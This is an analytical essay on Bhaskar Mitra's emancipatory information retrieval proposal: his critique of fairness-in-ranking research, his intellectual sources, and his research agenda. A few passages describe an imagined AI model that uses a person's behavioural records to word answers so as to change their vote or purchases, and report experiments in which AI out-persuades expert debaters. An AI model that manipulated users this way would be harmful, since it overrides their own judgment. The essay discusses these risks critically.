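# Bhaskar Mitra's "Emancipatory Information Retrieval": the proposal, its intellectual sources and its reception

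## What is emancipatory information retrieval, and why does Mitra think fairness research is not enough?

Information retrieval (IR) is the field of computing that studies and builds systems for finding information, including web search engines and recommender systems, which suggest things like songs, products or job openings. Emancipatory information retrieval is the computer scientist Bhaskar Mitra's proposal that IR researchers make ending oppression an explicit goal and judge their work by whether it brings that goal closer. Much of his argument is against earlier research on fairness in search, including research he co-wrote.

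### How search systems work, and how researchers score them

A search engine estimates the relevance of each item in its collection, meaning how well the item meets the need behind a query, and lists the items in order. The field's classic advice, the probability ranking principle, is to sort items from the most to the least likely to be relevant. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, note that the principle was by then four decades old and that it gives searchers the most useful list under many of the field's usual measures.

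Researchers compare retrieval systems on shared benchmarks, each made up of a fixed collection of documents, a set of queries, and a record of which documents are relevant to which query. A typical score is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. It adds up the relevance of the listed items, giving less weight to those further down, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. The weight at position i is 1/log₂(1 + i), which is 1.0 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Such scores leave a lot unmeasured. For example, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that a high overall nDCG in hiring software does not guarantee that the ranker works equally well across demographic groups.

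Matching queries to documents describes a library catalogue better than it describes current search systems. In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, Mitra describes search engines that model their users as well as their documents, and that influence what people buy, how they argue about politics and what publishers produce. Chatbots go further, because they both select the material and write the answer. Mitra (2024) notes in *Search and Society* that conversational search went from an aspiration to deployment across the web in about two years. He worries about its use for persuasion. In the slides for a talk titled *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, he imagines an assistant that uses detailed records of a user's behavior to phrase each answer in whatever way is most likely to change that person's vote or purchases.

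A system that can do that is worth controlling. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) use "authoritarian capture" to mean that a state, a company or a wealthy individual takes over a platform to impose an ideology or serve private interests. They prefer the broader term "information access", which covers chatbots as well as search and recommendation.

### From ranking research to a political proposal

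Mitra spent 19 years at Microsoft, first on the Bing search engine and then at Microsoft Research. He was one of the early researchers to apply neural networks to ranking. He co-organized the first workshop on the subject at SIGIR, the field's main conference, co-wrote a book about it, and helped develop MS MARCO, a widely adopted benchmark for testing neural rankers. SIGIR gave him its early-career award for this work in 2024. He also worked on fairness, and *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) proposed one of the principles he now criticizes.

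In June 2025 Microsoft told Mitra that it was laying him off, and he decided not to look for another job in big tech. In his post *Why I Am Leaving Big Tech* (2025), he traces his reasons to a concentration of power in the industry. They include the material support that he says large technology companies gave to genocide in Gaza, the hype around AI, and the shrinking range of things that corporate ethics researchers may criticize.

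The proposal predates his departure. In *Search and Society*, a preprint from March 2024, Mitra urged the field to stop reacting to the harms of each new technology and to decide first what kind of future its systems should serve. He put the needs of society first, then those of users and content producers, and those of system owners last. The journal version appeared in March 2025. Mitra had posted a second preprint, "Emancipatory Information Retrieval", that January, and the *Information Retrieval Research Journal* published it in December. It defines emancipatory information retrieval and sketches seven kinds of project, from protecting platforms against capture to organizing within the research community. A conference paper, *Emancipatory IR* (2026), and the more polemical *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, from June 2026, continue the argument.

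Mitra defines emancipatory IR as research into how to give people access to information in ways that "challenge all forms of human oppression", and adds that this work must be part of a "broader collective emancipatory praxis".

Mitra uses "emancipatory" to refer to two moral aims, the humanization of all peoples and the elimination of oppression, which together would let everyone flourish. He means structural oppression, such as colonialism, racism, patriarchy, casteism, transphobia and ableism. Because the aims cover all peoples, a project that improved search for one marginalized group by intensifying surveillance of another would not qualify.

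The second half is more unusual for a computing paper. Mitra takes the term "praxis" from the educator Paulo Freire, and it means reflection combined with action that aims to change social structures. A new ranking method, however well-meant, is therefore emancipatory IR only if it is part of a wider effort by people pressing for change. Mitra also counts building such movements as research in its own right.

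Mitra also holds that technology and society shape each other, so researchers can choose which systems to build and can decline to build some of them. This position rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and that society can only adapt. If determinism were right, researchers could at best soften the effects of new technologies.

The other concerns how the field measures success. Mitra borrows a contrast between praxis and "proxies", which are measurable stand-ins for an outcome, such as a place on a benchmark leaderboard. When researchers aim to top the leaderboard, he argues, scientific understanding suffers, and the groups with the most data and computing power end up setting the direction for everyone else. He has experience of this problem from MS MARCO, which had its own leaderboard. Its organizers compared themselves to the Pied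 Piper because they were leading much of the field into particular lines of research. Mitra would keep benchmarks, but he wants researchers to use them to understand a problem and to measure success by what changes for people.

### The liberal frame and the critical frame

By 2026 Mitra was using the term "liberal frame" for the approach he was arguing against. He contrasts it with a critical frame, which he wants the field to adopt.

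| | Liberal frame | Critical frame |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Good properties of a system, such as fairness, transparency or sustainability | Good outcomes for society, such as social justice, emancipation or democracy |
| Methods | Mostly algorithmic: fair ranking, fact-checking, privacy tools, explanations | Repair, refusal to build, rival technologies, movement building |
| Values | Sometimes passes as apolitical; on Mitra's reading it favors individual rights, equality, free speech and markets | Openly political, with feminist, anti-racist, decolonial and anti-capitalist commitments among others |

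The first row shows the main contrast. Researchers working in the liberal frame define a good system without saying what a good society would be. Mitra sees the appeal, since IR researchers hold very different politics and might agree on fairness long before they agreed on justice. But after several years of working on fair ranking, he concluded that this approach is self-defeating. He argues that without a stated social goal, nobody can tell whether the research is succeeding or when to refuse a line of work.

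Mitra's goal is nondomination, a condition in which no group holds oppressive power over another. In his view, fairness and transparency are means to that goal, and researchers should ask whether each moves society toward it. A critical approach also requires structural analysis, which means studying a search engine together with the power relations around it, including who owns it, who profits from it and who can change it.

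Mitra's account of knowledge implies a limit to benchmarks, which treat documents and information needs as independent of the search system. Mitra thinks the system, the documents, the needs and the surrounding society all shape one another, and that a static dataset cannot capture this. For example, when publishers write to rank higher in search results, the ranking algorithm changes the collection it searches.

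This list also includes praxis. For example, researchers might agree on red lines, such as a ban on studying AI-generated advertising whose core purpose is to manipulate public opinion at scale, or they might build public-service platforms to compete with commercial ones.

Mitra calls the older work the foundation of the current discussion, credits it with prompting his own move from neural ranking to social questions, and describes the liberal frame as incomplete. It is less clear how much room he would leave for it. In *Search and Society* (2024), he rejected the idea that IR should seek any single "universal" social ideology and asked for a plurality of humanistic and emancipatory visions. By 2026 his ultimate goal was a unified critical approach, and he said explicitly that it should not become one frame among several. The two positions are compatible only if he had always meant a plurality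 within critical thought.

### Where fairness research falls short

The research Mitra criticizes began with a real defect in relevance ranking. People look mostly at the top of a list, so a small difference in relevance can become a large difference in exposure, the share of users' attention that an item receives because of its position. Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking by relevance puts all the men first. If attention falls with rank according to the nDCG discount, the men average about 0.71 units of exposure and the women about 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03.

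Researchers have proposed several fixes. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) require that each item receive attention in proportion to its relevance. A single ranking usually can't achieve this, because how much attention each position gets is unrelated to the items' relevance scores. They therefore apply the rule across a series of rankings, so that an item that gets too little attention in one moves up in later ones. Diaz and colleagues work with one query at a time. Under their principle of equal expected exposure, items of the same relevance should receive the same exposure on average, which a system can achieve by shuffling equally relevant items each time someone submits the query.

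Mitra tests both principles on an example. Assessors have judged two articles about the US civil rights movement equally relevant, but one is anti-racist and the other is white supremacist.

If exposure is 1.0 at the top of the list and 0.63 in second place, a system that always shows the same article first gives it 1.0 and the other 0.63. Under equal expected exposure, the system alternates them, and each averages (1.0 + 0.63) / 2, or about 0.815. Equity of attention gives the same result over many searches, since equally relevant articles should receive equal attention. Diaz and colleagues measure a system's error as the squared distance between the exposure it gives and the exposure it should give. The fixed order has an error of about 0.068, and alternation has none. Their formula also includes the amount of exposure that goes to relevant material, which is the same under both policies,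 so alternation appears to reduce the error without any loss. (They model attention somewhat differently, which would change the 0.63 but not the even split.) The calculation gives the same result whichever article is the white supremacist one.

Mitra discusses a pair of articles and objects that "surely these two articles do not deserve equal exposure." He thinks fairness researchers have treated documents as interchangeable commodities with relevance scores, when documents also affect how people make sense of the world. He argues that the field needs a view of what is good for society in order to say which perspectives do harm.

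A defender of exposure fairness could reply that the relevance labels were wrong. Mitra does not address this reply, but it has some merit. He acknowledges that IR researchers sometimes count authority and factual accuracy toward relevance. If the assessors had done so here, they would presumably have given the white supremacist article a lower grade, and the principle would then have ranked it below the other article every time. With only two articles, it would still receive an exposure of 0.63, but in a large collection, better articles would push it much further down.

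But this moves the political judgment into the labels, because somebody has to write the assessors' instructions. Assessors can reject many white supremacist claims about history as false, but a writer can also mislead through selection and emphasis while getting each fact right. To mark that article down, the assessors need some view of what is wrong with it. This rejoinder extends Mitra's argument, though a more technical study comes close to it. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) suggest that the field adopted relevance as a measure of what items deserve largely for convenience, and that designers should make clear whose judgment of worth the scores represent. In their simulations, relevance scores inferred from users' clicks also failed two of the five conditions they set for such a measure: accurate scores were missing for many items, and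 the scores did not support reliable comparisons between items or groups. Singh and Joachims touch on the problem in a footnote, where they say that the men's small lead in their example might come from 3% of employers being biased, but they set that possibility aside.

The example shows that equal exposure rests on an earlier judgment about value, but it is an easy case, because hardly any IR researcher would defend the second article. Mitra's point is more contentious when he applies it to research on whether search systems favor one party or one end of the political spectrum. He calls the assumption that both sides merit equal exposure "algorithmic bothsidism". Yet even-handedness is sometimes useful. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention for candidates listed on an election information site, and few voters would want the site's owner to rank them by merit. Mitra does not want owners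 to make such decisions either. He wants platforms to leave room for community participation and democratic negotiation.

Mitra also objects to how fairness research works in practice. Fairness measures usually treat race or gender as a variable with a few fixed values, and treat the groups as interchangeable, which leaves out the history that made the unfairness matter. Applying the measures also requires data on who belongs to which group, and a government could use that data to target the people the research was meant to protect.

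Treating injustice as a fairness problem also narrows the choice of remedies. A standard example in this literature is an image search for "CEO" that returns mostly men, and the standard fix is to adjust the mix of pictures. Mitra suggests giving part of the results page to scholars, activists and artists who could explain how the work of women and people of color came to be undervalued. He thinks this would do something about the injustice, while adjusting the pictures protects the system from a charge of bias.

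Mitra also questions whether search companies use the methods that fairness researchers develop. In 2024 he acknowledged that companies might be using them without announcing it, and complained that outsiders lacked the access to find out. By 2026 he was saying that there is little evidence of meaningful use in the dominant search platforms. This lack of evidence only weakly suggests that the methods go unused, because the companies hold the relevant information. His underlying point, that researchers can publish a fairer ranking method but have no power to make anyone deploy it, holds either way.

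### Responsible AI, AI safety and alignment

That lack of power shapes Mitra's view of "responsible AI", the label under which technology companies study and try to reduce the harms of their products. He respects many of the people who do this work but objects to the limits on it. According to Mitra, company researchers may discuss fairness or harmful stereotypes as long as the company looks conscientious, but they may not discuss its profits, military contracts or concentration of wealth, and they must always attribute the threat to someone outside the company. He concludes that such research mainly serves to build the company's reputation. Mitra is an insider who left in protest, so his account draws on long experience but reflects only one person's view.

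Mitra is harsher about AI safety. In his slides, he describes it as a community with "backing from powerful elites and huge capital", rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. He treats the study of existential risk as its foundation, and elsewhere says that the "AI safety" framing strips social justice out of the responsible AI agenda. The slides give no arguments for their claims about AI safety. They also omit work within the field on a concern close to his own, such as *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power.

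Mitra's objection to alignment, the effort to make AI models act in accordance with chosen values, is more specific. He distrusts talk of aligning models with "human values" because it presupposes values that everyone shares and draws attention away from the companies that choose the models' values. People who use the models, or whom the models describe, have little means of contesting that choice. Mitra accepts that one common alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has been quite effective at stopping models from producing certain kinds of offensive and harmful text. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the preferred ones.

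Mitra has tried to turn this objection into a working rule. In *What Is IR-for-Good?*, a post for a conference track they chaired, Mitra and Maria Heuss (2025) consider a hypothetical paper that claims to protect users by aligning a language model with particular social values. They would have its authors explain who decides what counts as harmful, whether the method could silence activists or marginalized people, and whether a reliable way of setting a model's values might make the platform more attractive to an authoritarian government.

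## Which critical traditions does the proposal draw on, and what does it take from each?

Mitra openly borrows the structure of his 2025 article from the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright and some of its moral vocabulary from Freire, whom he draws on far more in later work. He also names feminist, decolonial, abolitionist and anti-caste scholarship as sources, but says much less about its arguments.

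### Wright's three tasks

Wright (2006), in *Compass Points*, used "emancipatory social science" to mean research that produces knowledge useful in challenging human oppression. He gave it the tasks of diagnosing and criticizing the world as it is, working out viable alternatives, and understanding how a society could move to them. He compared these tasks to a journey, in which the critique explains why people should leave, the theory of alternatives describes the destination, and the theory of transformation describes the route.

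Mitra adopts all three tasks, quotes the comparison, and words his own definition much as Wright did. Wright (2009), in *Why Real Utopias?*, explains that "emancipatory" identifies a moral purpose, which is to eliminate oppression and create the conditions for human flourishing. Mitra explains the word in nearly the same way, except that he adds the humanization of all peoples, a central idea in Freire. He also widens the claim. Wright wrote of challenging "various forms" of oppression, and Mitra's definition covers "all forms". (His abstract still has "various".)

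Wright attached conditions to each task, and Mitra keeps only some of them. For the first task, Wright thought researchers had to show that specific features of institutions cause harm, not just that people suffer or that life is unequal. In his view they also need a theory of justice, because calling something a harm is a moral judgment. His own theory was that everyone should have broadly equal access to the means of living a flourishing life and of taking part in decisions that affect them. By the time of his presidential address to American sociologists, *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, Wright (2012) had made the choice of moral principles a separate task, which brought the total to four. Mitra uses the three-task version. He names many oppressions that should end, but he sets out no principles for choosing between projects that help different oppressed groups.

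Wright's distinction between equal access and equal opportunity would have strengthened Mitra's case against fairness research. Wright illustrates it with a lottery at birth that gives 10% of babies a flourishing life and 90% a life of deprivation. Opportunity is equal because everyone has the same chance, but hardly anyone would call the result just. Shuffling equally relevant items, which satisfies the principle of equal expected exposure, is also a lottery. The luck evens out over thousands of searches, but it may not for a query that only a handful of people ever submit. Mitra criticizes the principle on other grounds.

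For the second task, Wright proposed three tests. An alternative is desirable if it fits people's moral principles, viable if it would keep producing the intended benefits once in place, and achievable if people could get there from existing conditions. Central economic planning appealed to many socialists but was not viable, because planners could not handle the information and the incentives were bad. Viability can also depend on the setting. Wright thought a generous basic income might work in a country with a strong sense of collective obligation and fail in a very individualistic one. Similarly, a search engine governed by its users might suit a close-knit community better than a large anonymous public.

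These tests were partly an answer to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that deliberate social change tends to do more unintended harm than unintended good, and that bigger changes do more of this harm. Wright disagreed, but he thought too many historical examples supported Hayek's argument to dismiss it. Mitra repeats the three adjectives but declines to describe any particular future, saying that people should imagine one together. This fits his politics, but it means the 2025 article contains no alternative that anyone could test.

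The third task, developing a theory of transformation, changes the most. In *Elements of a theory of transformation*, Wright (2009) says that a full theory explains four things: why harmful social structures persist, where they have gaps and contradictions, which way unplanned change is heading, and what strategy follows. He attributes the persistence of these structures to coercion, institutional rules, ideology and material interests. Institutional rules can protect the structures by making harmless kinds of protest much easier than threatening ones.

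In place of this, Mitra asks for a "theory of change", a planning method in which a group states its long-term goal and identifies the conditions that have to hold first. A researcher can write one for a single paper, which is an advantage. But unlike Wright's version, it need not explain why those conditions don't already hold. Mitra says that theories of change should rest on theories of power, but the 2025 article does not supply one. He comes closer in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, where he argues that powerful institutions fund and publicize only the research that leaves their power intact. This is the kind of explanation Wright wanted, because it accounts for how an industry can absorb years of criticism without changing much.

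Mitra notes that Thema Monroe-White had already adapted Wright's framework in 2021 to propose an emancipatory data science. Monroe-White was largely concerned with who enters the profession, and warned that data science could reinforce existing hierarchies if few Black and Indigenous people and other people of color worked in it. Mitra likewise counts the lack of diversity among IR researchers as one of the harms to diagnose. He also cites a 2021 survey by Young and colleagues, who found four components of emancipation in earlier research on information systems (agency, dialogue, inclusion and rationality), but he doesn't organize any of his proposal around them.

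Wright was writing about capitalism. Mitra's examples of structural oppression, which range from colonialism to ableism, leave out class, although he condemns capitalism elsewhere in the article. He lists a broader range of wrongs than Wright but explains less fully how any one of them works.

### Freire's classroom

In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, Freire (1970) attacked the "banking" concept of education, in which the teacher deposits knowledge in students, who receive, memorize and repeat it, and who count as good students if they accept it meekly. He proposed problem-posing education instead, in which teacher and students examine the students' own situation together and look for ways to change it. He wrote that banking education treats students as "objects of assistance", while problem-posing education makes them critical thinkers (quoted in New Learning Online's *Freire on Education Which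 Liberates*).

This rests on Freire's view of liberation. He begins the book with humanization, which he calls humankind's central problem, and he thinks that people cannot receive it from somebody else. The oppressed have to take part in their own liberation, or their rescuers are treating them as objects. In the summary of his first chapter, Freire describes liberation as "a mutual process" rather than a gift or a self-achievement.

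Mitra came to rely more on Freire over about two years. In *Search and Society*, he applied the banking critique to his own colleagues. He thought it would be narcissistic for a few ethics specialists to work out the answers and "deposit" them with the rest of the field. He also wondered whether a results page could let searchers talk to one another and add context to what they found. The 2025 article reduced this to a single question about whether IR systems could offer spaces for dialogue. *Information Access of the Oppressed* is the only one of the three works that bases its argument on Freire.

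There, Mitra and colleagues put the technologist in the teacher's place and the user in the student's. The two differ in power rather than skill, because technologists can change a platform while users need someone's permission. The authors also borrow Freire's criticism of "converts", people from the oppressing side who sincerely want change but insist on directing it because they do not trust the people they want to help. The authors apply the word to technologists who hope to protect marginalized groups by building fairer or safer systems, and call themselves "recovering" converts. This reasoning underlies Freirean design, their method for letting communities change and take over a platform themselves.

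The analogy is inexact because Freire's teacher decides what counts as knowledge, while a technologist controls the tool that people use to look for it. A company could give users excellent critical material through its search engine but no say in how it is run. Community control has its own danger, since a community could run a search engine that spreads propaganda. Mitra and colleagues recognize this second danger and say that transferring ownership is not enough. They say communities also need Freire's kind of dialogue, in which people come to understand the power relations they live under.

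Ellsworth (1989), a critic from within the same tradition, gives some reason to doubt that dialogue can do this. *Why Doesn't This Feel Empowering?* discusses a course on race relations that she created at the University of Wisconsin–Madison after a fraternity built a racist effigy for a themed party. She and her students followed the advice on empowerment, student voice and dialogue in the literature of critical pedagogy, the educational movement associated with Freire. She reported that doing so aggravated racism, sexism and classism in the class, and even banking education.

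Ellsworth blamed the literature's rationalist assumptions, the power relations it left implicit, and the question of who gets to produce valid knowledge. Students aren't equally free to join an open discussion if some risk more than others by speaking frankly, and the teacher who invites them to speak still grades the course.

Mitra and colleagues do not discuss Ellsworth, but they have partial answers. They reject the idea that one design could suit every community, and they expect negotiation within communities as well as between them. They review participatory projects in which organizers consulted people but made the decisions themselves. They also acknowledge that oppressors could exploit an open platform.

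Her question about valid knowledge is harder for them to answer. They chose the first set of design problems themselves, although they leave it to communities to pose the problems about what people should learn from a platform. They also want critical scholarship to inform the platform's debates, so that participants can distinguish a structural understanding of oppression from "reactionary narratives". Someone has to decide which is which, and a participant who thinks the scholarship is wrong about her own community would start the discussion at a disadvantage.

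Bizzell's *Power, Authority, and Critical Pedagogy* suggests one answer to Ellsworth's objection. Bizzell thinks left-liberal teachers worry about promoting their values because they assume all power oppresses, when some power, such as authority, can be legitimate. Mitra and colleagues could say openly that they are claiming authority and explain what would justify it. They do something like this for content moderation, where they accept that every platform needs rules and ask for democratic ways of making them. They don't do the same for their choice of theory, so I think Ellsworth's objection stands on this point.

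### Feminist, decolonial, anti-caste and abolitionist work

Mitra doesn't devote a paper to any of the other traditions. In the 2025 article, a single sentence about human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, lists nine strands of politically committed research and cites 22 works. The list is useful in a short manifesto because it gives IR researchers a place to start reading, but it doesn't show what each tradition would change about a search engine. Mitra had attempted more of this the year before, in *Search and Society*.

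Mitra discusses feminist work in the most detail. He reports Shaowen Bardzell's argument that feminist theory can help designers both by criticizing existing designs and by generating new ones. His proposal to teach history on image-search pages criticizes an existing design and offers a new one. The 2025 article cites five works that Bardzell wrote or co-wrote but does not state her argument. Mitra mentions *Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, in part of a sentence, as an example of feminist thinking in data science.

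The philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, wronging people in their capacity as knowers, also appears only once, when Mitra says that platforms may favor some ways of knowing over others. The idea is more important to the argument in 2026, when Mitra and colleagues use epistemic justice to explain why a European search engine would not satisfy them. It might free Europe from American companies and still leave out the perspectives of the global south.

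Mitra's 2025 article puts postcolonial and decolonial research under one heading and does not mention a disagreement between the two that he describes in *Search and Society*. There he quotes Lilly Irani and colleagues, who in 2010 defined postcolonial computing by its attention to power, legitimacy and participation when cultures meet. He then cites Syed Mustafa Ali, who prefers "decolonial" computing and objects that the postcolonial version puts culture ahead of political economy and does not address reparations. In the 2025 article, *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, appears only as an entry in a list.

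The two sides might therefore want different things from IR. A researcher persuaded by Irani and colleagues could study how a search interface works across cultures, while one persuaded by Ali would have to ask who profits from it and what they owe. In his own decolonial example, which is more modest than either, Mitra suggests that fairness researchers work with local legal scholars, because laws on affirmative action differ between countries.

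Caste gets the least. Mitra names casteism in list after list of oppressions, and he takes part in South Asian anti-fascist organizing, so the concern is hardly decorative. But the 2025 article only cites the anti-caste research, including a 2021 paper on algorithmic fairness in India by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues and two 2022 papers by Vaghela and colleagues. When Mitra translates the various traditions into proposals for IR in *Search and Society*, he offers none on caste. The nearest thing comes in *Information Access of the Oppressed*, where Mitra and colleagues mention that a community might build a way to learn about queer Dalit history. (Dalits are people whom the caste system places at the bottom.)

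Abolitionist thought has a clearer practical consequence. Mitra uses the organizer Mariame Kaba's definition of abolition, which is creating the conditions to dismantle prisons, policing and surveillance, and building institutions that keep people safe without them. He concludes that IR researchers must make sure nobody can use their technology for surveillance, imprisonment or war. This is a demanding rule, since the same search methods that help a historian can help an intelligence agency. In the 2025 article he cites Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) and a 2020 paper by Chelsea Barabas on AI in criminal law as abolitionist work, but doesn't explain either. The line he does quote from Benjamin comes from her later book on imagination, which she calls an invitation to escape "the tyranny of dominant imaginaries".

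Mitra could reply that he needs only what these traditions have in common. In *Search and Society* he says that they all see technology and society as shaping each other and all call for structural change. These shared views support his attack on technological determinism, but they don't settle a research agenda, because the traditions disagree about what to build and what to shut down. Mitra admits that how politics should inform computing research is still an open question, and that some evidence suggests the neighboring fields he admires have not achieved their aims.

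### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Benjamin's phrase is related to the sociotechnical imaginary, a concept Mitra takes from science and technology studies. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future that guides what technology gets built. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in a 2009 study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Mitra quotes their description of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed" visions.

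Jasanoff and Kim's definition of an imaginary describes visions that institutions have already stabilized. Mitra uses the term in this sense when he asks whose imaginaries IR treats as normal, and how reliance on advertising shapes the systems that researchers think of building. But he also wants researchers to write new imaginaries, informed by feminist or abolitionist thought. A vision that a dozen people sketch at a workshop does not yet meet the definition, because no institution has stabilized it and few people hold it. Mitra seems aware of this, since he says that new imaginaries will need new institutions and funding.

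### Two precursors in information science

In 1976 the information scientists Nicholas Belkin and Stephen Robertson had already argued that their field must rest consciously on a "social ideology" and be willing to limit its research in the public interest. Mitra quotes their reasoning at length in *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*. They argued that researchers must work out their position before they face conflicting demands, because otherwise they may not notice the conflict until it is too late. The argument applies well to a field with commercial and military funders, since a researcher who first thinks about surveillance when offered a grant already has a reason to find it acceptable.

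The passage doesn't specify which ideology the field should adopt. Mitra at first refused to look for a single answer, but eventually took one from Christian Fuchs, who wrote a 2009 paper on critical information theory. Fuchs wanted scholars to study how information relates to exploitation and domination, side openly with the dominated, and work toward a "classless, nondominative, co-operative, participatory democracy". Mitra derives both nondomination and his hope for a unified critical approach from Fuchs.

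The 2025 article does not cite Fuchs and discusses Belkin and Robertson in one sentence. So the principle that Mitra now treats as the test of good IR research comes from a source outside the original proposal. Until he found that principle, he had not met Wright's demand for an explicit moral standard.

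## What research does the proposal call for?

Mitra's 2025 article lists seven projects for emancipatory IR and asks researchers to apply three practices to each: diagnosing harms, imagining alternatives and elaborating a theory of change. He gives each project only a few paragraphs and leaves the detailed agenda to whoever takes it up. His suggestions fit the three practices roughly as follows.

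| Project | Diagnosis | Alternative | Route to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against capture | A few owners or a government can control or block a platform | Decentralized search infrastructure | New bodies to own, govern and moderate it |
| Safeguard against surveillance | Search engines log people's behavior to improve ranking | Good ranking with little or no behavioral data | Privacy law, real consent, refusing security agencies' money |
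| Safeguard against manipulation | Disinformation, and AI that could tailor persuasion to each user | None specified | Policies and research norms against such uses |
| Safeguard against dehumanization and inequitable outcomes | Stereotyping, erasure and unequal access to opportunities | Fairness research grounded in the history of each injustice | Outside audits that hold companies to account |
| Promote emancipatory pedagogy | Platforms amplify powerful people | Results pages that teach and support dialogue | Communities of experts, revenue sharing with local newsrooms |
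| Expose and reduce ecological and human costs | Energy and water use, unpaid or underpaid data work | Research that accounts for its full costs | Dropping harmful lines of work, meeting online |
| Build a community | Funders and companies steer the field | An inclusive community with its own funding | Workshops, protection from reprisals |

The last column is the weakest part of the agenda. It lists measures that would help, but Mitra rarely explains why a company or government would agree to them. The projects on surveillance, capture and inequitable outcomes are easier to start, because each contains a technical problem that an IR researcher would recognize.

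### Ranking without click data

Commercial search engines record what people click, and sometimes how they move the mouse, to work out which results satisfied them. If most people who search for "jaguar" choose pages about the car over pages about the animal, the engine can rank the car pages higher. Mitra objects that this makes good search depend on surveillance. An authoritarian government may get hold of the logs and use them to intimidate activists and journalists.

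Mitra therefore wants retrieval methods that work well without behavioral data, and stricter rules for any data that platforms collect. He mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it. A platform could in principle use it to learn from behavioral data it cannot read.

A ranker can work without clicks by comparing the text of a query with the text of a page, but researchers would need to measure how much worse the results get. Someone with access to a search log could train a ranker with and without click data and compare the nDCG scores for different kinds of query. The loss would probably vary, because clicks are most informative for queries that thousands of people type and can't help with one that nobody has typed before. A click-free engine might do fairly well on unusual questions but worse on short, ambiguous queries or breaking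 news.

### Searching across a decentralized network

Mitra asks what new indexing and ranking problems arise when many independent operators run a search platform together, but he doesn't try to answer the question. Unlike a search engine with one central index, a decentralized one has to select which servers receive each query and then merge their results into one list, even though the servers' scores may not be comparable.

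For example, many ranking formulas give extra weight to rare words. A common weight is log₂(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a medical archive and a poetry archive each hold 1,000 documents, and "vaccine" appears in 500 of the medical documents and two of the poems. The word's weight is 1 in the medical archive and about 9 in the poetry archive. If each server scores its own documents, a poem that mentions a vaccine in passing may outrank a clinical guide.

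The servers can fix this by pooling their word counts, which gives a weight of about 2 everywhere. But in a network that anyone can join, a spammer or a government could run a server that reports false counts to raise its own pages in the rankings. A useful test would start with a network that ranks nearly as well as a central index, then corrupt or disconnect a growing share of the servers and measure how quickly the results get worse.

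A network that passed this test would still solve only part of the problem Mitra sees. He warns that decentralized platforms can be just as hostile to marginalized people as centralized ones, and says they also need new ways of sharing ownership and moderation.

### Auditing platforms from outside

Mitra wants outsiders to be able to check whether companies use fairness research in their products. Auditors can send the same queries from different accounts and places, save the results, count who appears, and note how high they rank. They don't need the company's cooperation, but they see only the results their test accounts receive.

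In *Search and Society*, Mitra says that researchers should use search logs to find out which harms are common, but very few fairness studies use them. Even inside a company, in his experience, demographic information is often available only for people who sign in, and they tend to be more loyal and satisfied than other users. An audit based on them may understate how badly the system treats everyone else.

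The proposed research on auditing search engines conflicts with the research on limiting surveillance. If a search engine keeps no behavioral records, it protects its users, but nobody can check later whose searches it served badly. Mitra recognizes part of this conflict, since he worries that fairness research encourages companies to collect more data on marginalized groups. As a compromise, volunteers could give their own search histories to an independent auditor, although they may not be typical users.

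### Two ways to change an image search for "CEO"

Image search shows most clearly how repairing a ranking differs from Mitra's idea of emancipatory pedagogy. Suppose the first ten pictures for "CEO" include two women, in fifth and ninth place. Using the nDCG discount as a rough model of attention, the women get about 15% of the exposure. A fairness researcher might re-rank the pictures so that men and women alternate. The women's share then rises to about 45% if a man comes first, or about 55% if a woman does.

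This approach is easy to measure. The researcher picks a target, such as equal exposure or women's actual share of CEO jobs, and reports how far the page is from it. The researcher can do the same for women of color. But matching the actual share reproduces the present inequality, and equal exposure misleads people about who runs companies.

Mitra would instead use the page to teach searchers the history behind the inequality. The pictures might appear beside an account of how employers kept women and people of color out of senior jobs.

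The share of women in the pictures would be the wrong measure for this, since it might not change. Mitra doesn't propose another one. Researchers could randomly assign people to the ordinary page, the re-ranked page or the teaching page, and quiz them a few weeks later on why so few CEOs are women. They would also need to check whether someone who just wanted a picture for a presentation could still find one. This experiment would measure what people learned, but Mitra wants to judge research by what changes in the world, such as whether women's chances of promotion improve.

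A page could use both methods, and the history might explain why the designers had changed the pictures. Deciding who gets to write that history is harder. Mitra wants IR systems to stop being neutral between oppressor and oppressed, but he doesn't want platform owners to decide who belongs in which group. He suggests, among other things, building communities of experts who add context to search results.

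### What persuasion experiments have found

Mitra's manipulation project is about hidden influence, unlike the open influence of a page that teaches history. In 2025 his case for the project rested largely on forecasts. He cited a 2024 World Economic Forum report that ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, along with papers warning about persuasive AI. He also warned that an assistant could soon word every answer to change the user's mind, and researchers have since tested several parts of that scenario.

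AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In text conversations about British policy issues, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

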